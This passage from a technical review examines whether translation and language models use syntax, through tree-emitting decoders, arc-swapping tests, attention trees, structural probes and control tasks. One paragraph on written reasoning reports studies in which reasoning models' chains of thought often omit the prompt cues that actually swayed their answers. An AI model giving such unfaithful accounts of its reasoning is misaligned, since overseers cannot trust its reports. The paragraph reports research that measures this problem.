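More specific evidence of grammar comes from sentences in which two separated words correspond to one word in the other language, like "put … out" and "löschte". A larger PARENT model scored slightly lower than an ordinary transformer on the general news tests (22.12 against 22.39) but did better on 18 of 20 measures for such sentences. In one example, the ordinary model wrote "the group aimed at the plan", while PARENT correctly wrote "the group to which the plan is aimed".

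A smaller experiment tested directly whether the models could tell subjects from objects. In "Das Pferd drängt der Vater", the object comes first, and only the article "der" shows that the father is urging the horse. Of 99 sentences with this order, PARENT got the roles right in 27 and the ordinary transformer in 21. Both results are poor, so an explicit tree does not guarantee that the model identifies the subject.

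Choshen and Abend argue that their gains are evidence against the idea that any graph would help as much as syntax, because writing out actions and adding a parent head help even without a graph network. However, all their tree models learned from real parses, and the ablations change only how the tree enters the decoder. The written actions also give the decoder extra computation steps. The results on difficult syntax favour their view, but a version with meaningless arcs would have tested it better.

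### Changing one arc

All these comparisons average over models or test sets. To test whether a particular arc affected a particular word, one can hold the trained model, the source sentence and the previously generated words constant, change the arc, and compare the probabilities of the next word before and after the change.

Suppose SD-NMT has written "The key to the cabinets" and must choose between "is" and "are". A Chinese source suits this test because Chinese verbs do not mark number. A German source would usually contain "ist", from which the decoder could choose "is" without any tree. Under the Universal Dependencies convention, the parser has already attached "to" and "the" to "cabinets", leaving "key" and "cabinets" on the stack, and a final action links them. Reversing that arc changes this action but none of the earlier ones. The probabilities below are made up.

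| | Original tree | Altered tree |
|---|---|---|
| Final action | RIGHT-ARC | LEFT-ARC |
| New arc | key → cabinets | cabinets → key |
| Word left on the stack | key | cabinets |
| Probability of "is" | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Probability of "are" | 0.05 | 0.25 |

If z is the original tree, z′ the altered one, and y the words so far, the effect of the arc is

Δ = log [p(is | x, y, z) / p(are | x, y, z)] − log [p(is | x, y, z′) / p(are | x, y, z′)]

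Here Δ = log 12 − log 0.8 = log 15, or about 2.7. The ratio of the probability of "is" to that of "are" is fifteen times as high with the original tree as with the altered tree. For NMT+RNNG, Δ would be exactly zero.

If the arc matters because it identifies the subject, the effect should follow English grammar in related sentences:

- With "The keys to the cabinet", reversing the arc should favour "is" instead of "are".
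- With "The key to the cabinet", reversing it should hardly change the choice between the two verbs, since both nouns are singular.
- Giving the second "the" a wrong head should matter much less than changing which noun is available as the subject.

A model could pass on some sentences and fail on others, so the average Δ and its spread would be more informative than a single pass-or-fail result. This fits Jacovi and Goldberg's proposal to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. For Choshen and Abend's decoder, researchers would have to change both the written action and the returned tree, because otherwise the decoder would receive conflicting accounts of the sentence.

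The main risk is that the altered state is unlike anything in training. SD-NMT was trained on trees from a parser that would almost never make "cabinets" the head of "key" in this phrase. Its output might change because the state is unfamiliar rather than because of how the model normally uses trees. For example, the probability of "is" could fall because the model spreads its probability over many unsuitable words. Researchers should therefore check that the probability of "are" itself rises, not just its probability relative to "is", and compare the effect with that of equally unusual changes that should not affect agreement.

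Ambiguous sentences reduce this risk because parsers produce both of their structures in training, so neither tree is strange. After "The woman saw the boy and the dog", the next word could be "was" if only the dog is the subject, or "were" if both the boy and the dog are. Tucker and colleagues used sentences of this form with the original BERT, which fills in a missing word. When they altered its hidden states towards the plural reading, plural verbs became more likely, as expected from the grammar. In *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021) likewise changed BERT's choice of verb by altering how it encodes the boundaries of relative clauses.

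No published study appears to have run the arc-changing test on a translation decoder that emits trees. The closest experiment is on GPT-2, which writes from left to right but emits no tree. Eisape, Gangireddy and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models*, used sentences that begin like "Even though the band left the party". "The party" may be what the band left, or the subject of a new clause, as in "the party went on". The researchers pushed GPT-2's hidden states towards one arc-standard analysis before the next word. At the best layer of the small model, continuations that fit the new-clause analysis became about eight times as likely on average. (The paper also gives this effect as 3 nats, which would be a factor of 20.)

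The controls were less convincing, because continuations that fit both analyses, or neither, did not change as predicted. Only one of the three kinds of probe produced the expected effects, and Eisape and colleagues describe the effects as small in absolute terms. Altering hidden states is harder to interpret than changing an emitted arc, because it may also affect information unrelated to syntax.

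A small Δ can also be misleading. The decoder still has the word "key" in its history and might use it to choose "is" whatever the tree contains. The tree could then be redundant in this short sentence but important in a longer one. Testing sentences with different source languages and different distances between subject and verb would help distinguish a tree that the decoder never uses from one that it needs only sometimes.

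### Written reasoning as a parallel case

Language models that write out their reasoning before answering raise the same question of whether the output depends on the account given with it. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defines faithful reasoning as a path from the prompt through the written steps to the answer, and a direct route past those steps as a shortcut. NMT+RNNG produces its words by such a shortcut past the tree. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that when a cue in the prompt influenced the answer, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 described that influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports unfaithful reasoning even without planted cues. Other researchers alter a written step, as one would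 alter an arc in a tree. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, found that a Gemma 2 model with nine billion parameters then went on to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics but 40.9% on harder reasoning tasks. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, edited steps in lookup puzzles, and a small Qwen3 model switched to the predicted answer in 88.2% of cases. When they replaced only the model's internal state at the step, it switched in 76.9%. They note that a model may react to edited text because the text has become inconsistent, a problem similar to that of an unfamiliar tree. Readers also cannot reliably tell from the text which steps matter. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, compared two similar self-checking remarks in one geometry solution. One left the model's chance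 of reaching its final answer unchanged, and the other raised it from about 52% to 94%.

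## Reading syntax from attention and hidden states

An emitted tree can leave out syntax that the model has learned. When NMT+RNNG attached "The" to "has", its hidden state may have contained the right attachment in a form that the parser failed to use. A tree can also contain more than the model uses, as NMT+RNNG's trees always do, because it translates without them. Researchers have therefore looked for syntax in the network's attention weights and hidden states. These methods don't require a decoder that emits trees, so they also work on ordinary translation models and large language models.

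### Trees from ordinary attention

In a transformer's encoder, each attention head has a table of weights between the source words, with a row for each word. (An attention head is unrelated to the head of a phrase.) If the row for "letter" has a weight of 0.7 for "wrote", one can treat 0.7 as the score of an arc from "wrote" to "letter". The Chu-Liu-Edmonds algorithm then extracts a tree from these scores, as it did for Tran and Bisk.

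Raganato and Tiedemann (2018), in *An Analysis of Encoder Representations in Transformer-Based Machine Translation*, extracted dependency trees from the attention weights of transformers that translate English into seven languages. Each model had 48 attention heads, and each head gave one tree per sentence. The researchers scored the trees against the gold trees of the 1,000 English sentences in PUD. They supplied the correct root for each tree because attention weights do not indicate it.

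| Trees | UAS |
|---|---|
| Random weights | 10.1 |
| Chain linking each word to the next | 35.08 |
| Best attention head | 38.87 |
| Supervised parser | 88.22 |

The best attention head, in the English-Chinese model, scores well above random weights but barely above the chain. None of the other 335 heads beats the chain by more than one point. Raganato and Tiedemann noticed that high-scoring trees tended to link each word to the next, so the heads that produced them probably scored well for the same reason as the chain.

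Mareček and Rosa (2018), in *Extracting Syntactic Trees from Transformer Encoder Self-Attentions*, combined the attention weights of all layers in an English-German model. If w[m, i] is the weight that position m gives to word i, their score for linking words i and j is

score(i, j) = Σₘ w[m, i] × w[m, j]

Two words score highly if the same positions attend to both. The score is the same in either direction, so it cannot show which word is the head. The researchers found no sensible way to add direction. They saw "surprising similarities" to standard dependency trees in a sample of 42 sentences but reported no accuracy figures.

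Mareček and Rosa (2019), in *From Balustrades to Pierre Vinken*, looked for phrases instead. They noticed that neighbouring words often attend to the same word, and treated each such run as a possible phrase. Their English-German trees scored 32.8 F1 against the Stanford Parser's, compared with 26.8 for the best baseline. For German-French, the scores were 43.6 and 34.8. This F1 is lenient because it accepts any phrase that does not cross one of the parser's. The baselines were balanced binary trees and an untrained network. Purely right-branching trees would have been harder to beat in English.

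Mareček and Rosa also explain why attention can be misleading. Above the first layer, the vector at the position of "wrote" already mixes in information from other words, so attending to that position is not the same as attending to "wrote". The network then combines the outputs of all the attention heads in a layer and may not use all of them.

Removing attention heads gives better evidence of whether the model depends on them. The survey *Syntax Representation in Word Embeddings and Neural Networks* (2020) reports an experiment in which removing 75% of a translation model's attention heads barely changed its translation score. The share of heads with a syntactic function rose from 17% to 40%. So out of every 100 original heads, 10 of the 17 syntactic ones remained, but only 15 of the 83 others. This suggests that the syntactic heads are more useful than most, although the model translated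 about as well without 7 of them.

### Attention trained on a parser's trees

Instead of searching for a syntactic attention head, one can create it. Wang, Wu and Liu (2019), in *Source Dependency-Aware Transformer with Supervised Self-Attention*, trained two attention heads in the encoder's top layer to reproduce a parser's tree of the source sentence. One had to attend from each word to its head, which they call its parent, and the other from each word to its dependents, or children. For "She wrote a letter", the target weights would be:

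| Word | Weights for the parent | Weights for the children |
|---|---|---|
| She | wrote: 1 | She: 1 |
| wrote | wrote: 1 | She: ½, letter: ½ |
| a | letter: 1 | a: 1 |
| letter | wrote: 1 | a: 1 |

The root has no parent, and "She" and "a" have no children, so these words attend to themselves. Training minimises

translation loss + 0.4 × L_parent + 0.4 × L_child

where L_parent is the sum of −log(weight on the correct parent) over all words, and L_child is the corresponding sum for children. The model needs no parser afterwards. To extract a tree, the researchers chose the parent with the highest weight for each word and used a maximum spanning tree algorithm to repair results that were not trees.

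On 1,000 Chinese sentences, selected to have 20 to 30 words and no unknown words, these trees had a UAS of 83.25% against the trees of the researchers' own parser. The researchers point out that the parser itself has a UAS of 83.7%, but that figure measures its accuracy against gold trees, so the closeness of the two numbers means little. If the parser were also 83.7% accurate on these sentences, the true accuracy of the extracted trees could be anywhere from 67.0% to 99.6% under the limits for agreement scores. Their accuracy would be about 70% to 72% if the model differed from the parser equally often on words the parser got right and words it got wrong.

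These trees are closer to the model's computation than NMT+RNNG's, because the parent attention head mixes information from each word's likely parent into that word's vector before the decoder receives it. Average BLEU on three Chinese-English test sets rose from 37.10 to 38.63. But Wang and colleagues did not train a version on meaningless trees, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from syntax. The decoder might also make little use of the output of these two attention heads.

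### Probes on hidden states

A probe is a small model trained to predict a grammatical property from another network's hidden states. Researchers run annotated sentences through the network and save the hidden state for each word. They then train the probe to predict the annotations from those hidden states, without changing the original network, and test the probe on new sentences.

Shi, Padhi and Knight applied the idea to translation in *Does String-Based Neural MT Learn Source Syntax?* (2016). They froze a recurrent encoder and trained a new decoder to write the source sentence's tree from the encoder's states. Raganato and Tiedemann also froze their transformer encoders and trained a one-layer decoder to label parts of speech. For English-Czech, this decoder scored 93.2 using vectors from the third layer and 87.1 using vectors from the sixth and last layer. The encoders therefore contained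 a good deal of grammatical information, even though their attention gave such poor trees.

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, designed a much simpler probe for whole trees. It relies on the distance between two words in a tree, which is the number of arcs on the path between them. In "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", "store" is right next to "was" in the sentence but four arcs away from it in the tree, while the subject, "chef", is one arc away.

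If hᵢ and hⱼ are the vectors of two words, the probe's distance between them is

d(i, j) = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

where B is a matrix that maps the vectors to a new space, and ‖·‖² is the squared length. B is the only thing the probe learns. Training adjusts it to minimise

Σ (1/n²) Σᵢⱼ |tree distance(i, j) − d(i, j)|

where the first sum runs over the training sentences and n is the number of words in each.

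In "She wrote letters", both "She" and "letters" are one arc from "wrote" and two arcs from each other. Suppose B maps "wrote" to the point (0, 0), "She" to (1, 0) and "letters" to (0, 1). The squared distances are then 1, 1 and 2, which equal the numbers of arcs. Linking the words so that the total distance is as small as possible recovers the tree She–wrote–letters. A second matrix represents depth by vector length, so words further below the root have longer vectors. The deeper word in each arc is the dependent, so the lengths also give the arc's direction.

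Hewitt and Manning trained probes on gold trees from the Penn Treebank, using the vectors of BERT and ELMo, an older LSTM language model. They measured the share of correct links, ignoring direction.

| Source of the vectors | Correct links |
|---|---|
| ELMo's word vectors, without context | 26.8% |
| Chain of neighbouring words (no probe) | 48.9% |
| ELMo-sized network with random weights | 59.8% |
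| ELMo, first layer | 77.0% |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% |

The random network is the most informative baseline because it mixes information between words but has learned nothing about language. Most of its 59.8% must therefore come from the word vectors, word order and the probe's training. Only the improvement over this baseline, about 17 points for ELMo, is evidence of what the language model learned. The trees follow the treebank's conventions because the probe learned from its annotations.

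According to *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a blog post on the method, its main limit is that a probe can show only whether a model's vectors encode syntax in a form that the probe can extract, not whether the model has learned syntax.

### Control tasks

A powerful probe might learn to parse by itself, using the vectors only to identify the words. To measure this risk, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, also gave probes a control task with random answers. In the dependency version, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. If "the" gets the third rule, it attaches to the last word in every sentence. Grammatical knowledge doesn't help, so the probe has to memorise the rule for each word. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real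 task minus accuracy on the control task.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real heads | Random heads | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear (a single learned matrix) | 89.0% | 82.4% | 6.6 |
| Network with one hidden layer | 92.3% | 93.0% | −0.7 |
| Network with two hidden layers | 93.9% | 92.0% | 1.9 |

The probe with one hidden layer learned random heads slightly better than real ones. Its 92.3% accuracy is therefore weak evidence of syntax in ELMo, although ELMo may well contain it. Results also depend on the probe's design, since dropout raised the bilinear probe's selectivity to 16.7 points and its accuracy on real heads to 90.4%. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents control tasks as a baseline for judging probes.

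Selectivity can also be misleading. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. That small gap made it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe alone. These labels depend only on which word is present, and the model's vectors contain that information.

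### Removing what a probe has found

Even a selective probe cannot show that the model uses the information. One test is to delete the information and see whether the output changes. For a structural probe, let U be a matrix whose columns are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span every direction B responds to. Each hidden vector h is replaced by

h′ = h − UUᵀh

Then Bh′ = 0 for every word, so the probe computes only zero distances and can no longer recover any tree. The model continues computing from the altered vectors. Removing any part of a vector may impair the model, so researchers also need to remove the same number of random directions for comparison.

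*H-Probes* (2026) reports such a test on a reasoning model with 14 billion parameters, using school mathematics problems. Its probes looked for the hierarchical structure of the solutions, not for sentence grammar. On problems the model had originally solved, removing the distance probe's directions lowered accuracy by 5.49 percentage points, while removing random directions lowered it by 2.75, about half as much. Removing the directions for both distance and depth lowered accuracy by 4.40 points, less than removing those for distance alone, so small differences between these figures deserve little weight.

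A removal test can overstate the role of syntax if the deleted directions also carry other information the model needs, such as word meaning. It can understate that role if the model has a second copy of the syntactic information elsewhere and translates as well as before. Tucker and colleagues instead changed a state in BERT from one reading of a sentence to another. This kind of test is more specific because researchers can predict which words should become more likely.

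### Syntax in large language models

Structural probes also work on newer models, but less well on the links that matter most for explanation. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2025) tested them on Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and BERT-large. The probes found links far more accurately than a baseline that links each word to the next, and unpredictable words hardly affected them. But they were biased towards linking nearby words. In simple sentences such as "The mouse quickly and silently moves", putting three words between subject and verb lowered accuracy on that link by about 40 percentage points. Nouns between the subject and the verb also caused errors, as "cat" can in "The mouse by the cat moves".

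A language model may still choose the right verb form in these sentences. The probe could be at fault, since it has to fit all distances with one matrix, so a link missing from its tree is poor evidence that the model lacks that link. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) makes a related distinction between how legible a grammatical relation is in the vectors, which its scores for individual relations measure, and how accurately a labelled parser would find it.

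Hidden states can also contain distinctions that no standard dependency tree includes. Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, trained structural probes on 13 language models with one to 27 billion parameters. They then measured the probe's distance between the second subject and its verb in questions like these:

| Question | Arcs between subject and verb | Probe distance compared with the first question |
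|---|---|---|
| What did she see *him eat*? | 1 | |
| What did she expect *him* to *eat*? | 1 | Longer |
| What did she think *he ate*? | 1 | Shorter |

The pattern appeared in most layers of each of the 13 models. The probe had learned only to match tree distances, which are the same in all three questions, so the difference must come from the models' vectors. The difference is modest, about 5% to 20% of the distance in the first question. Word order does not explain it, since the two words are adjacent in both the first and third questions. Chen and Chin argue that the pattern fits phase theory, Noam Chomsky's proposal that sentences are built in stages that close off when complete.

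Chen and Chin also ran a causal test in which they replaced the internal vector of the main verb with that of a verb that takes another type of clause, leaving the words unchanged. The theory predicts that the distance between subject and verb and the distance between "what" and that subject should move in opposite directions, and they did in 8 of the 13 models. This shows that information about the main verb affects how later layers encode the rest of the sentence. But Chen and Chin measured the effect with the probe, not in the models' output, and they leave open whether the models' behaviour depends on it. They also cite a 2025 comparison of 32 models by Agarwal and colleagues, in which the accuracy of structural probes did not predict how well the models did on pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences.

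A translation decoder that produced a perfect Universal Dependencies tree would draw the same arc between subject and verb in all three questions. If the decoder's hidden states resembled those of the language models, they would contain a difference that the tree leaves out.

### Writing from meaning graphs

A model's ability to write sentences can also differ sharply from its ability to write formal analyses of them. *Scoring Both Directions* (Dan, September 2026) compared the two abilities in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 5 on the same English sentences, giving the models three examples of each task. The analyses were meaning graphs from the English Resource Grammar, a large hand-written grammar. Their nodes stand for the concepts in a sentence and their edges for roles, such as who acted and what was acted on. The program ACE uses the grammar to convert sentences into graphs and back.

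| System | Writing the sentence, BLEU | Producing the graph, F1 | Graphs without any mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.65 | 57.2 | 0.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 76.34 | 65.5 | 1.4% |
| ACE | 61.81 | 91.0 | 50.5% |
| Best trained network | 77.17 | | |

BLEU and F1 are not comparable, so the models can only be contrasted by how they rank against the other systems. Opus wrote sentences about as well as a network trained on roughly a million pairs, but its graphs scored 25.5 points below ACE's. ACE has an advantage on graphs because the correct graphs come from its own grammar and its ranking component was trained on these sentences. ACE's BLEU score covers only the 79% of graphs for which it could generate a sentence.

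The models' sentences also preserved most of the meaning. When Dan used ACE to turn Opus's sentences back into graphs, the graphs matched the originals with an F1 of 89.8, compared with 91.0 for the human sentences.

Some of the failure is clearly due to notation. For example, the grammar has separate names for different senses of "find" and treats "send back" as one concept. Opus gave 74% of the concepts their exact names, but scored 84 F1 when Dan compared only the underlying words. Nearly all the graphs were in a valid format, so the models had learned the general form from the examples but not the grammar's vocabulary.

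Naming errors explain only part of the gap with ACE. Opus recovered 84% of the edges between concepts it had named correctly and Sonnet recovered 74%, while ACE recovered 95%. Ignoring edge labels helped little, so most of the remaining errors were wrong attachments. Some attachments are also conventions, as with prepositions in dependency trees, and Dan attributes both kinds of error to the grammar's conventions. Fine-tuning on the notation might help, as it seems to with dependency trees, but adding examples and allowing longer reasoning did not close the gap in Dan's experiment.

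Writing from a graph is an easier task, so the good sentences don't prove hidden competence either. The graph supplies the concepts, and a model can often infer the roles from general knowledge. Given "dog", "bone" and "eat", it can write that the dog ate the bone without using the edges. One could test this by reversing the roles in the graph, since a model that uses the edges should then write that the bone ate the dog.

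When a model leaves relations out of its written graph, probes could help to show whether it lacks that knowledge or is only unfamiliar with the notation. *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs* (2026) describes a linear probe that recovers from the hidden states of Llama 3 8B which things in a text are related and how. If a selective probe of this kind found the omitted relations in the same model, the model would have encoded them but failed to write them down. Researchers could then remove or change those relations in the hidden states to see whether the model used them to write its sentences. They would need a model with public weights, and Claude's weights are not public.
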